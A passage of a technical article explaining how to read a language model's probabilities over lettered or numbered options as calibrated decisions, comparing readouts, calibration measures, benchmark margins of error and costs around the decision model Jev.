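# Reading decisions from a language model's probabilities over numbered options, and when fine-tuning is needed

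## Asking a language model to choose from a list

Much of the work that software does with language comes down to picking one item from a fixed list. Suppose a company's help desk receives this message: "You charged my card twice for March, and now I can't log in to see the invoice." Four teams could take it, and the program that sorts the mail has to name one of them. It also needs to know how likely the choice is to be right, because a person can look at the doubtful cases. A useful answer has this form:

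| Team | Probability |
|---|---|
| Billing | 0.62 |
| Account access | 0.30 |
| Technical faults | 0.06 |
| Sales | 0.02 |

The company can use these probabilities to route messages. For example, it could send a message straight to a team if that team's probability is above 0.80, and otherwise to a human dispatcher. This message would go to the dispatcher, which is sensible because the customer has two problems.

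A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can sort such a message without any training on the company's mail. People usually ask these models a question and wait for a written reply, but written replies are awkward for a program to use. Its code has to find the team's name somewhere in the reply, and Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, list delay and badly formatted answers among the drawbacks. A written reply also doesn't give the caller a probability to compare with a threshold, as the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) notes. However, the model computes probabilities before it writes its first word. A readout is a procedure that turns those into one probability per option, without generating a reply.

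### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A capital letter or a digit is usually its own token. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would fit next. Many of the experiments below use Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens.

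The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 3, 1 and 0 for three options into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The model's next-token probabilities are the result of applying softmax to the logits of the whole vocabulary.

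A forward pass is one run of the network over its input. Writing a reply takes roughly one pass per token, which is why long answers are slow, but a decision can take only one pass. In the letter readout, the prompt lists the four teams as A, B, C and D and asks for a single letter. After one forward pass, the program looks up the logits of those four letters and applies the softmax to them alone. A variant with numbered options can handle lists longer than the alphabet.

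A language model first learns to predict the next token from an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have added a fifth team to the list. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on examples of a particular task, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In Li and Wagle's experiments with the four-billion-parameter model, LoRA trained 32.5 million numbers, less than one percent of the total. An unmodified or "frozen" model is a released model that has not been changed for the decision task.

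### Calibration

The help desk's rule works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often its answers are right. Of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.80, 80% should be right. If only 75% of the answers at 0.90 are right, the company sends 25% of those messages to the wrong team instead of the 10% it planned for.

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, meaning the probability of the preferred option. In each group it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and it averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic:

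| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 8 | 0.90 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Low confidence | 2 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14. Confidence differs from accuracy by 14 percentage points on average, and it is too high in both groups.

ECE depends on how many groups the answers are divided into. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, use ten groups and Li and Wagle use fifteen, so small differences between their figures mean little. A useless model can also get a perfect ECE of zero. For example, if 70% of all mail belongs to billing, a program can do this by answering "billing, 0.70" to every message.

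The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. For each question it takes the difference between the probability of every option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), squares the differences and adds them up. The average over all questions is the score, and lower is better. If the double-charge message does belong to billing, the answer in the first table costs

$$(0.62-1)^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.06^2 + 0.02^2 \approx 0.24$$

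and if it belongs to account access, the cost is about 0.88. The lazy program that always answers billing, with 0.10 for each other team, averages 0.48 despite its perfect ECE. A model that put all its probability on the right team every time would score zero.

Miscalibration is often easy to reduce. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, before the softmax. Take the three options with logits 3, 1 and 0 again, and a temperature of 2. The logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0:

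| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Probability at temperature 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

Changing the temperature does not change which option is most probable, because dividing the scores by a positive number keeps their order, so accuracy stays the same. To choose the temperature, one finds the value that gives the highest probability to the correct answers on a set of questions with known answers. A single temperature raises or lowers confidence on all questions together, so it cannot correct a model that is overconfident on yes/no questions and underconfident on ratings. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits a separate temperature for each type of question.

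### Reading letters before 2026

Around 2018, the standard way to use a language model as a classifier was to attach a new output layer, called a classification head, to a pretrained network such as BERT and train it on labelled examples. The set of labels was then fixed, so adding a fifth team at the help desk required more training.

*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) traces how that restriction disappeared. Pattern-exploiting training turned classification into filling a blank with one of a few chosen words, so that the model's ordinary token probabilities determined the class. With GPT-3, in 2020, it became common to compare the likelihoods of possible answers without any task-specific training. Geuter and colleagues call reading the answer from the model's logits an established way to evaluate models on multiple-choice exams, and cite Hendrycks and colleagues, whose 2021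 benchmark MMLU contains exam questions across many subjects.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large pretrained models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in this format, meaning that the probability a model gave an option roughly matched how often that option was correct. Instruction tuning, which gets a model to answer the question, can also make it overconfident. Tang and Zheng add that in instruction-tuned models, the letter with the highest first-token probability sometimes differs from the answer the model would write out.

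By 2022 the main parts of this method existed, but few people treated them as a product. People used the letter probabilities mostly as a convenient way to score exams.

### Jev

That changed on 14 September 2026 (several papers give the 15th), when the company TypeSafe AI announced a hosted model, Jev, that produces no text. Its founder, Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, described it as the first "System One model", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. The caller sends a state, which is whatever text or data the decision depends on, together with one or more questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to the service lists three types:

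| Type | What it asks | Example for the help desk | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which option from this list? | Which team should take the message? | The choice, a probability per option, a confidence |
| Noul | Is this statement true? | The customer reports a double charge. | One number from 0 to 1 |
| Score | Where on this ordered scale? | How urgent is it, from 1 to 5? | The score, a probability per level, a confidence |

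Yes/no questions and ratings are also choices from a list. A yes/no question has two options, and a rating has options that follow an order.

Almeida claims that the system has a new model architecture, a "parallel sampler" that produces all outputs at once, and a training method named Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs. RLCD is meant to produce probabilities that match how often the model is right, whereas chatbots are trained to give replies that people like. According to the announcement, responses take 70 to 500 milliseconds, input costs 4.2 cents per million tokens, and output is free. Almeida also says that Jev "can't" hallucinate, which is true only in the sense that it cannot return a team that is missing from the list. It can still pick the wrong team, and a letter readout from any ordinary model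 is also limited to the listed teams.

Outside researchers have tested some of these claims. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a response time of about 0.2 seconds, well inside the advertised range. On a collection of 10,938 choice and yes/no questions, Duan and colleagues found that Jev was right 78.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.053. GPT-6-Luna, a general OpenAI model run without reasoning, was right slightly more often, at 80.9%, but its ECE was twice as large. These results are decent support for the claim that Jev gives usable probabilities. However, in controlled tests of probability, the same researchers found that Jev often identified the most likely outcome but substantially overstated its probability.

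TypeSafe has published neither Jev's weights nor its training data. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release and concluded that the evidence can neither confirm nor refute the company's claims about Jev's architecture and training method. In those papers, Jev's clearest advantages were speed and cost, and its way of producing answers had not by itself shown any accuracy advantage over comparable readouts from label probabilities.

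Developers started using Jev before the question was settled. *Jev in the Wild* (Ling, Xue and Ye, 2026) counted 1,865 new public code repositories using Jev in its first week. Of the projects it examined, 81% used choice questions, 72% used yes/no questions and 45% used scores. Open imitations followed within weeks. By October Microsoft was selling a rival, Decision-1, at the same price per input token. According to *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026), Microsoft built it by further training Qwen3.5-9B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

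Some of the open imitations involve no training. SemIf, for example, reads the letter logits of an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B, while reflex fine-tunes the same model with LoRA. Li and Wagle noticed that reflex got 79.7% of a public set of test questions right and SemIf got 80.5%. If that is typical, an ordinary language model can already do the job, and much of the effort going into decision models is unnecessary. Whether any gains from further training require a special architecture or reinforcement learning is a separate question. A team that can use a released model as it is needs no training data and can switch to a better model as soon as one appears.

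### JevBench and its margin of error

The test questions in that comparison come from JevBench, a community benchmark for decision models which *Bongard* (2026) credits to Standhartinger and contributors. Its leaderboard listed more than 60 Jev-style systems by late September 2026 and rates them on accuracy, calibration, speed and cost. Most experiments outside the leaderboard use its 231 public items, since the maintainers keep the other questions secret. (Confusingly, *JevBench* (2026), a November paper on coherence testing, presents a different benchmark under the same name.)

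The public set has 231 items, of which 48 are easy, 72 standard and 111 hard (Stambler, 2026, *P(Yes)*). Across the set, 74 items are yes/no questions and 37 are longer than 1,500 tokens. The benchmark's creators wrote the easy and standard items. The hard items ask a model to apply policies, compare dates or follow rules with several steps. Two language models wrote them and reviewed each other's labels. That is a reason for some suspicion, but the labels seem to hold up fairly well. When Yang and colleagues looked for items whose official answer a strong reasoning model kept disputing, they found only three among the hard ones.

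Such a small set cannot support fine distinctions. If a system's true accuracy is 80%, chance in the selection of 231 items produces a 95% margin of

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{231}} \approx 0.052$$

or about five percentage points either way. The gap between SemIf and reflex is two questions. It gives no reason to think that fine-tuning hurt, and it would be just as compatible with a modest benefit.

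The effective sample is even smaller, because the easier tiers hardly separate good systems any more. *Bongard* reports that one model scored 100% on the easy items and 97.2% on the standard ones. Nearly all the remaining differences come from the 111 hard items, where the margin of error at 65% accuracy is about nine points.

Comparing two systems on the same questions helps somewhat, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Li and Wagle use a sign test, which counts only the questions where one system is right and the other is wrong, and checks whether either system wins more of these than chance would explain. If the systems differ on 20 questions, one must win at least 15 for the result to pass the usual 5% threshold. That is a lead of ten questions, or a little over four points on the full set.

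The public items are also an imperfect guide to the secret ones. Geuter and colleagues tried to predict systems' leaderboard scores from various sets of questions, and the 231 public items predicted the scores much less accurately than 2,352 questions they had built to mirror the benchmark's mix of tasks.

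## How numbered options are turned into probabilities

The letter readout gives every option a one-token label, so one set of next-token probabilities is enough to compare the options. Li and Wagle label the options with numbers, which can go as high as the list requires. But a number such as 12 often takes two tokens, so most of their procedure converts token probabilities into a probability for each complete number.

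### The prompt and the formula

The prompt starts with the text that the decision depends on. The options follow, one per line, and then an instruction. For the help desk it would look like this:

```
State: Which team should take this message? "You charged my card
twice for March, and now I can't log in to see the invoice."
Options:
[1] Billing
[2] Account access
[3] Technical faults
[4] Sales
Select one option. Answer only with its bracketed numeric identifier.
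```

For a yes/no question, the two options describe what counts as yes and what counts as no.

The program sends this in the model's usual chat format, with reasoning switched off, and starts the reply itself with "Best answer: [". Without that prefix, the reply might begin with "The", "Billing", or a bracket, and the probability would be spread over these. After the prefix, a number is almost the only sensible continuation, so choosing option 3 means continuing with "3]".

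For each option k, the program looks up the probability of every token in the completion "k]", given everything before that token. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities to get a score, and then applies the softmax to the K scores:

$$s_k = \sum_{t=1}^{n_k} \log p(c_{k,t} \mid x, c_{k,<t}), \qquad P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

Here x is the prompt including the prefix, $c_{k,t}$ is the t-th token of the completion for option k, and $n_k$ is the number of tokens in that completion. Adding the logarithms of probabilities and then taking the exponential is the same as multiplying the probabilities. So the two formulas together multiply the token probabilities for each option, then divide each product by the sum of these products over all options.

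*JevOut* (2026), a study of how added context changes the answers of decision models, also scores numbers the way Li and Wagle do. One of its points of comparison is the likelihoods that an unmodified Qwen3-1.7B assigns to numbered labels.

### An example with twelve options

Suppose a list has twelve options and the tokenizer splits numbers into digits. After the prefix, the model gives "1" a probability of 0.50 and "7" 0.40. The other valid digits share 0.08, and tokens that cannot begin an answer share the remaining 0.02.

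After "1", the number can end or continue. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.30 to "]", 0.60 to "2", 0.06 to "0" and 0.02 to "1", which leaves 0.02 for all other tokens. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that the closing bracket has probability 1 after 7, 12 and every other number that cannot take another digit.

| Option | Token probabilities | Product | After division by 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
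| 7 | 0.40 × 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 0.50 × 0.60 × 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 × 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.50 × 0.06 × 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 0.50 × 0.02 × 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2–6, 8 and 9 together | 0.08 × 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The closing bracket separates option 1 from option 12. The 0.50 on the first token covers options 1, 10, 11 and 12, so a program that stopped there would rank option 1 highest. Option 1's own probability is only 0.15, the share in which the bracket comes straight after the digit. Because every completion includes the closing bracket, none is the beginning of another, as "1" is of "12", and the program never counts the same probability twice.

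The readout picks option 7, which has a probability of 0.40. Ordinary text generation that takes the most likely token at each step would instead give option 12, which has a probability of 0.30. It would produce "1", then "2", then the bracket, fixing the first digit before any complete answers are compared.

Li and Wagle's results show a small effect of this kind. They ran the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B both ways, reading the probabilities and letting it write the number. Accuracy was 81.4% either way on JevBench, whose public items have at most six options, and the two methods also tied on five other benchmarks with single-digit option numbers. Their accuracies differed on the two benchmarks with longer numbers. On MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with up to ten options per question, reading the probabilities got 377 of 800 questions right and writing the number got 368, a difference of about one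 percentage point. On Banking77, which asks for one of 77 kinds of bank query, reading led by 15 questions out of 3,080, or about half a point. The choice of method therefore matters more for speed and for having probabilities than for accuracy.

### The probability that goes elsewhere

The products in the table add up to 0.97, but the missing 0.03 is no longer visible after the division. Li and Wagle use "legal mass" to mean the share of next-token probability on tokens that continue a valid label. In the example, legal mass is 0.98 at the first token and 0.98 again after "1".

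With a suitable prompt, a model assigns very little probability to anything other than the option labels. Geuter and colleagues measured this for letter labels on four unmodified models and three sets of questions. The average probability outside the option letters was at most 0.7% for every combination of model and question set, and less than 0.1% for Qwen3.5-4B.

Sometimes the most likely next token is not one of the listed options. For Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, it was "Neither" on nine questions. For the larger Gemma 4 31B, it was "None" or "NONE" on seven questions whose options did not fit the facts supplied. In such cases the readout discards the most likely answer and rescales the probabilities of the listed options to sum to one, so the result looks like any other distribution. A program that already has the next-token probabilities can also record the legal mass, which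 is the total probability of the listed options before rescaling, without running the model again. A low value is a good reason to send the case to a person.

A badly matched prompt can do much more damage. Geuter and colleagues also gave their chat-style prompt to a version of Gemma 4 31B that had not been instruction-tuned or trained on the chat format's markers. It put 0.13% of its probability on the option letters. The readout rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to one, and 41.1% of the resulting answers on the public JevBench items were right, compared with 91.8% for the instruction-tuned version.

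### Scoring every option after one reading of the prompt

To score twelve completions, Li and Wagle's program runs the model on the prompt once, stores the intermediate results computed for each token, and reuses them so that it only has to process the digits of each completion. The simplest alternative, running the model on the whole prompt twelve times with a different number at the end each time, would repeat a lot of work, since the prompt may have hundreds of tokens and each completion has two or three.

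The completions form a tree, in which numbers with the same first digit share a branch:

```
Best answer: [
 ├─ 1 ─┬─ ]         option 1
 │     ├─ 0 ─ ]     option 10
 │     ├─ 1 ─ ]     option 11
 │     └─ 2 ─ ]     option 12
 ├─ 2 ─── ]         option 2
 ├─ ...
 └─ 9 ─── ]         option 9
```

Processing the prompt gives the probability of each first digit. A short second pass processes the digits 1 to 9 in parallel and gives the probabilities of what follows each one. A third pass, over the second digits of 10, 11 and 12, gives the probabilities of the closing brackets for those three options. The model doesn't need to process the brackets, because nothing comes after them. The twelve options therefore add only twelve tokens, nine first digits and three second digits. With a 650-token prompt, the model processes 662 tokens, while twelve separate runs would take more than 7,800.

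When the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the tree has $\lfloor \log_{10} K \rfloor + 2$ levels. That is two levels for up to 9 options, three for up to 99 and four for up to 999. The prompt pass covers the first level, which leaves one to three short passes. In places Li and Wagle describe this as scoring all the options in a single pass, but their own cost estimate counts two for JevBench, and two is correct for lists that short. (Their fine-tuning method trains on the same tree.)

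Two passes should be enough for longer lists too. The program knows every digit in advance, so it can feed in whole numbers as a batch instead of waiting for one level to finish before starting the next. *JET* (Ding, 2026) does this with longer answers on models that use only attention, the mechanism by which a network looks back at earlier tokens.

Sharing the prompt takes more care with a model like Qwen3.5-4B. Only 8 of its layers use full attention, which reads a separate stored result for each earlier token. The other 24 keep a running summary that every new token changes. If the program scores option 1 and then goes straight to option 2, the summary still contains traces of option 1. Ding ran into this kind of problem when an early version of JET changed 9 of 20 test answers compared with scoring every candidate separately. Restoring the original summary before each candidate made all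 20 choices match.

When prompt sharing works correctly, its results match those of full computation exactly or almost exactly. Ding compared 541 requests with and without prompt sharing on two small Qwen models, and every output was identical. The version with sharing, which also reset its memory more efficiently, was about 2.2 times as fast. Li and Wagle checked their stored results against full recomputation on questions with images and found differences of at most 0.00001.

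### What changes with the tokenizer

The tree above assumes a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits, as the Qwen and Llama 2 tokenizers do. The tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi-4 groups up to three digits, so every number up to 999 is a single token followed by a bracket. For lists of up to 999 options, the tree therefore has two levels, and one short pass after the prompt completes the scoring. Numbers from 1,000 upwards again take several tokens, but the closing bracket still distinguishes the completions.

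In the worked example, grouping digits would also make 12 compete with 7 and 1 at the first token, so choosing the most likely token would no longer commit the model to a first digit before the full numbers had been compared. Options 1 and 10 would no longer share a first token, which matters when Li and Wagle fine-tune the model. The two kinds of tokenizer belong to different models with different training, so there is no reason to expect the same probabilities from them.

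The stored results are valid only if the prompt consists of exactly the same tokens for every option. If a tokenizer merged the end of the prompt with the start of the completion, for example into a single token for "[1", the prompt would end differently for option 1 than for option 7, and the stored results would not be valid for both. Li and Wagle's program therefore tokenizes the prompt and completion together and checks that the result starts with the prompt's own tokens. Ending the prefix with an opening bracket prevented such mergers in every tokenizer they examined.

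Tokenizing the full text also avoids a problem with Llama 2's tokenizer, which treats the start of any text as the start of a word. If a program tokenizes "1]" by itself, the tokenizer adds a word-start marker that would not be there in the middle of a sentence. The program would then score a sequence that the model would not normally produce. Qwen's tokenizer gives the same tokens with both methods. Li and Wagle tested the numbers from 1 to 1,000 with five tokenizers, and the completions stayed distinct in all of them.

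### What a decision costs

Li and Wagle estimate that a million JevBench decisions with the four-billion-parameter model cost about $30. They arrived at this figure by counting arithmetic operations, since a measured price would depend on the hardware and on how well someone has tuned the software. The calculation has three steps:

1. Qwen3.5-4B performs about 7.36 billion operations per input token.
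2. The hosting company Fireworks charges $0.20 per million tokens for models of up to 16 billion parameters, the largest of which need about 32 billion operations per token. At the same price per operation, Qwen3.5-4B costs 0.20 × 7.36 / 32 = $0.046 per million tokens.
3. A JevBench decision has 653 input tokens on average, and 653 × $0.046 is about $30 per million decisions.

The step that scores the closing brackets adds only 2.3% to the operations, so they count the output as free.

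| System | Estimated cost per million decisions |
|---|---|
| Numbered readout, 0.6 billion parameters | $4 |
| Jev | $27 |
| Numbered readout, 4 billion parameters | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a large OpenAI model, writing its answer | $2,477 |

The $30 estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more. With a different reference model, it falls to $22. At Fireworks' list price for small models, which is higher per operation, it would be $65 or $131. Still, a price near Jev's looks realistic, because Together AI already sells a decision model built on Qwen3.5-4B for $0.04 per million input tokens. Even $131 is about a nineteenth of the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol.

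The available timings are less informative. Li and Wagle's program took 194 milliseconds per decision with the 4B model, while SemIf, the letter readout of the same model, took 46. But Li and Wagle's program used 32-bit arithmetic and SemIf used 16-bit, and Li and Wagle had not tried to optimise for speed.

### Letters and their supposed limit

With nine or fewer options, numbers work in nearly the same way as letters. Every label is a single token, and a program could stop after the first digit without confusing any two options. Numbers and letters start to differ at ten options, because the digit 1 can then be a whole label or the start of 10.

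Letter readouts can handle at least 255 options, more than enough for the 77 in Banking77. Duan and colleagues label their options A to Z, then AA, AB and so on, skipping any combination that the tokenizer would split. They use the first 255 such labels, each a single token for both Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B, the two models they turn into decision models. Their prompt ends with "The correct answer is (", which serves the same purpose as Li and Wagle's prefix, and one forward pass gives a probability for every option. Li and Wagle leave letter-based systems out of their Banking77 comparison because they argue that letter readouts can handle no more than 16 or 26 options, which is true of the programs they tested but not of letter readouts in general.

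The number of suitable single tokens in the vocabulary therefore limits a one-pass readout. Such labels are less convenient than numbers because someone has to check them again for every new tokenizer. A few, such as AM and AT, are also words, which might raise or lower their probability for reasons unrelated to the option. Numbers don't require a list of checked labels, and they continue past 255.

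Geuter and colleagues use only the letters A to P, so their readout takes at most 16 options at a time. For longer lists, their program splits the options into groups of at most 16, finds the winner of each group, and compares the winners in a final round. With 256 options, this takes 17 forward passes. They have not evaluated this mode systematically. One weakness is that two strong options in the same group can't both reach the final round.

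The one direct comparison of accuracy by outsiders comes from Geuter and colleagues. They applied both readouts to the unmodified Gemma 4 31B and scored them by Capability, their combined measure of accuracy and calibration. The number readout scored 80.5 and the letter readout 79.6. Differences between systems on this test typically have a margin of error of about two points, so a 0.9-point difference is no reason to prefer either. Geuter and colleagues chose the letter readout because it needs only one pass.

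Geuter and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate of how long the extra pass takes, because generating one token of text also takes one pass over one new token. With fast serving software, a one-pass decision took their 4B model 30 milliseconds and their 31B model 44 milliseconds, while a generated token took about 4 and 20 milliseconds. By this estimate, scoring the brackets would add about 13% to the small model's response time and 45% to the large model's. With their default software, the extra pass could take about as long as the decision itself. The extra pass needs very little arithmetic, but every pass has to fetch all the model's weights from memory, even if it processes only a few tokens. The added time doesn't matter for a help desk, but it might for a program that makes thousands of decisions in sequence.

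Li and Wagle's own comparison is more favourable to numbers. On six benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, the numbered readout of Qwen3.5-4B averaged 78.6% and SemIf averaged 75.4%. The numbered readout alone was right on 313 questions and SemIf alone on 154, a difference that chance cannot explain. Li and Wagle attribute the lead to the model seeing all options together and to no label being the beginning of another, but SemIf, which uses single letters as labels, shares both features. The lead must come from something else, such as the wording of the prompt, the prefix, the numerical precision, or this particular model handling digits better than letters as labels. The comparison shows that their complete method works better on these benchmarks, but not that numbers are the reason.

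### A separate question for each option

Another approach uses no labels and gives each option its own prompt. LLM2Jev, an open project by the developer Yinsongxu, uses each prompt to ask the model whether that option is right, then compares the probabilities of "yes". The help desk needs four prompts, such as "Should billing take this message?", and Banking77 needs 77. A different project with the same name in lowercase, llm2jev by the developer tic-top, reads labels from a joint prompt, according to the *AnyJev Technical Report*.

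On the public JevBench items, LLM2Jev got 76.2% right, by the project's own count, and the numbered readout of the same model got 81.4%, a lead of 12 questions out of 231. By the sign test, that lead is significant only if there were no more than about 30 questions that exactly one of the two systems got right. The two totals don't show how many such questions there were, so they are at most weak evidence that the numbered readout is more accurate.

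The argument behind them, that many decisions are comparisons, is stronger. For the customer with the double charge and the failed login, the model could give a confident "yes" for both billing and account access, because each team really could take the message. The company wants to know which team fits better, but neither prompt has the model compare them. Li and Wagle point out that an option such as "none of the above" makes sense only if the model can see the options above it.

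An experiment by Geuter and colleagues also suggests that a model chooses better when it can see all the options together, as it does in a prompt with letters or numbers. They built a version of Qwen3.5-4B that reads the state and question once, then processes each option in its own segment, hidden from the others. This avoids processing the same prompt again for each option and prevents the order of the options from affecting the answer. After fine-tuning, the variants of this design scored between 0.6 and 2.4 points below the letter format on seven sets of decisions. Geuter and colleagues trained each variant only once and consider these differences to be within noise. But the losses were largest on the two sets where the options have to be compared with each other, and most of the gap disappeared when they listed all the options in the shared part of the prompt.

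### Scoring the option's own text

The last alternative is to score the option's words instead of its number. Ding's JET multiplies the token probabilities of each option's text, such as "Billing" or "Account access", and divides by the total for all options. Li and Wagle apply the same rule to "1]" and "2]". If the two texts have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, the options get probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

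Scoring each option by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in its name is direct, but the result depends on how the options are worded. Suppose "Billing" is a single token with a probability of 0.20, and another team's name has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.60. The other team's score is 0.60⁴ ≈ 0.13. Scaling the two scores to sum to one gives "Billing" 0.61 and the other team 0.39. Longer names are at a disadvantage because their scores are products of more numbers below one.

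A common correction is to average the logarithms over the tokens of each name, which Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, use for one of their readouts:

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|} \log P(o_i \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad P(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in option i. In the example the scores become 0.20 and 0.60, so the rival now wins by 0.75 to 0.25. The correction overshoots because the later words of a long name are often easy to guess from the earlier ones, like "and" in "Account access and login". Both rules are arithmetically valid, but they give different winners from the same token probabilities, and the customer's message provides no basis for choosing between them.

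Numbers mostly avoid this problem because the model reads the full text of each option in the prompt, while the program scores only a short label with no meaning of its own. Azizi and colleagues found that meaningful option names can override the definitions written beside them, which is another reason to prefer neutral labels. Whatever the labels, two options that mean the same thing still split the probability between them, so a third option can win even when most of the probability went to the shared meaning.

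Several groups have run the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, so it offers a rough comparison of three kinds of readout:

| Readout | Tested by | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Li and Wagle | 1,200 | 77.1% |
| Letters (open-alternative-jev) | Li and Wagle | 1,200 | 71.9% |
| Letters (SemIf) | Li and Wagle | 1,200 | 71.5% |
| Letters (their own readout) | Geuter and colleagues | about 1,200 | 69.8% |
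| Option text | Ding | 14,042 | 66.4% |

Differences between the samples explain some of the spread. SemIf scored 69.2% on Geuter and colleagues' sample, so that sample seems to be about two points harder. Ding also used a version of the model with weights compressed to 8-bit precision. These differences are probably too small to explain the gap of almost eleven points between the top and bottom rows, but the prompts also differ. MMLU questions have only four options, so two-digit numbers, long lists and the tree of digits cannot have contributed to the numbered readout's lead. With an unmodified model, the wording around the options deserves as much testing as the choice between letters and numbers.

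## What unmodified models achieve on decision benchmarks

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) points out that an unmodified model's accuracy is the baseline for judging what fine-tuning adds. Li and Wagle measured this accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B, using the numbered readout with reasoning switched off. For comparison, they ran four open decision systems on the same questions and had GPT-5.6 Sol write its answers.

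### Qwen3.5-4B on JevBench

| System | Trained for decisions? | Right, of 231 | Right, of the 111 hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing its answer | No | 218 (94.4%) | 98 |
| Winnow-12B, built on Gemma 4 12B | Yes | 200 (86.6%) | 83 |
| Numbered readout, Qwen3.5-4B | No | 188 (81.4%) | 72 |
| SemIf, same model | No | 186 (80.5%) | 67 |
| reflex, same model | Yes | 184 (79.7%) | 66 |
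| open-alternative-jev, same model | No | 175 (75.8%) | 66 |

The numbered readout got two more items right than SemIf and four more than reflex. Both differences are well within the margin of error, so the three systems are about equally accurate on this set, although only reflex was trained for the task. According to Li and Wagle, reflex's developers now ship the unmodified model instead.

The unmodified model got all 48 easy items right, 68 of the 72 standard ones and 72 of the 111 hard ones, so 39 of its 43 errors were on hard items. It did worst on questions about dates and quantities, getting 5 of 15 right, and it got 21 of the 37 long items right. GPT-5.6 Sol got 98 of the hard items right, so most of them are answerable, but a small model that answers without reasoning first misses many of them.

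Scores are much lower on the leaderboard's secret questions. Li and Wagle list official results on 308 of them, where random guessing would score about 29.3%. SemIf scored 26.3% and reflex 28.2%, neither distinguishable from guessing with so few questions. Jev scored 36.7%, and the best system in the list, a fine-tuned 4B model called Plumb, scored 38.0%. The numbered readout has no official score on these questions, but it uses the same model as SemIf and does about as well on the public items, so there is little reason to expect it to score much higher. An accuracy of 81% on the public set therefore doesn't mean that a model will be as accurate on other decisions.

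### Six larger benchmarks

The numbered readout's lead over SemIf on Li and Wagle's six general benchmarks, 78.6% against 75.4%, is much firmer, since they contain 4,000 questions.

Its 313 wins and 154 losses leave a net lead of 159 questions, which came from four of the benchmarks:

- 67 from MMLU and 55 from its harder successor MMLU-Pro
- 20 from ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions
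- 17 from WinoGrande, where the model has to work out which of two things a sentence refers to.

The two systems tied on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, and on SciQ, where both got 399 of 400 science questions right. So the better readout helped mainly on exam questions, and it might not help someone whose decisions resemble BoolQ's.

With a suitable prompt and readout, the unmodified model matched the 78.8% average that reflex reached with training. The unmodified model's written answers averaged 78.4%, almost the same as its readout.

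### Decisions about images

Qwen3.5-4B can also read images, and the numbered readout works for them without any changes. The program puts the image before the state and scores the numbers as usual. Li and Wagle tested this on two benchmarks, each with a control run in which they withheld the image:

| Benchmark | Questions | With the image | Without it | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 1,292 | 82.4% | 15.2% | 2.2% |
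| MMStar | 1,498 | 64.6% | 28.8% | 26.9% |

MMBench repeats each question, rotating the options so that the right answer appears in every position. It gives credit only if the model is right every time, which is why guessing scores so low.

The control without images matters because a model can sometimes infer the answer from the wording of the question and the options. The model evidently did this on some MMBench questions, since 15.2% is well above chance. On MMStar, whose questions were selected to require the image, the model did little better than chance without it. Most of the accuracy on both benchmarks must therefore come from the images.

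Qwen, the model's developer, reports higher scores for written answers, 89.4 on MMBench and 78.3 on MMStar. Li and Wagle warn that these are not directly comparable with their own scores, but the differences could still mean that the model does better on images when it can write more than a number.

### OpenDecisions and the Capability score

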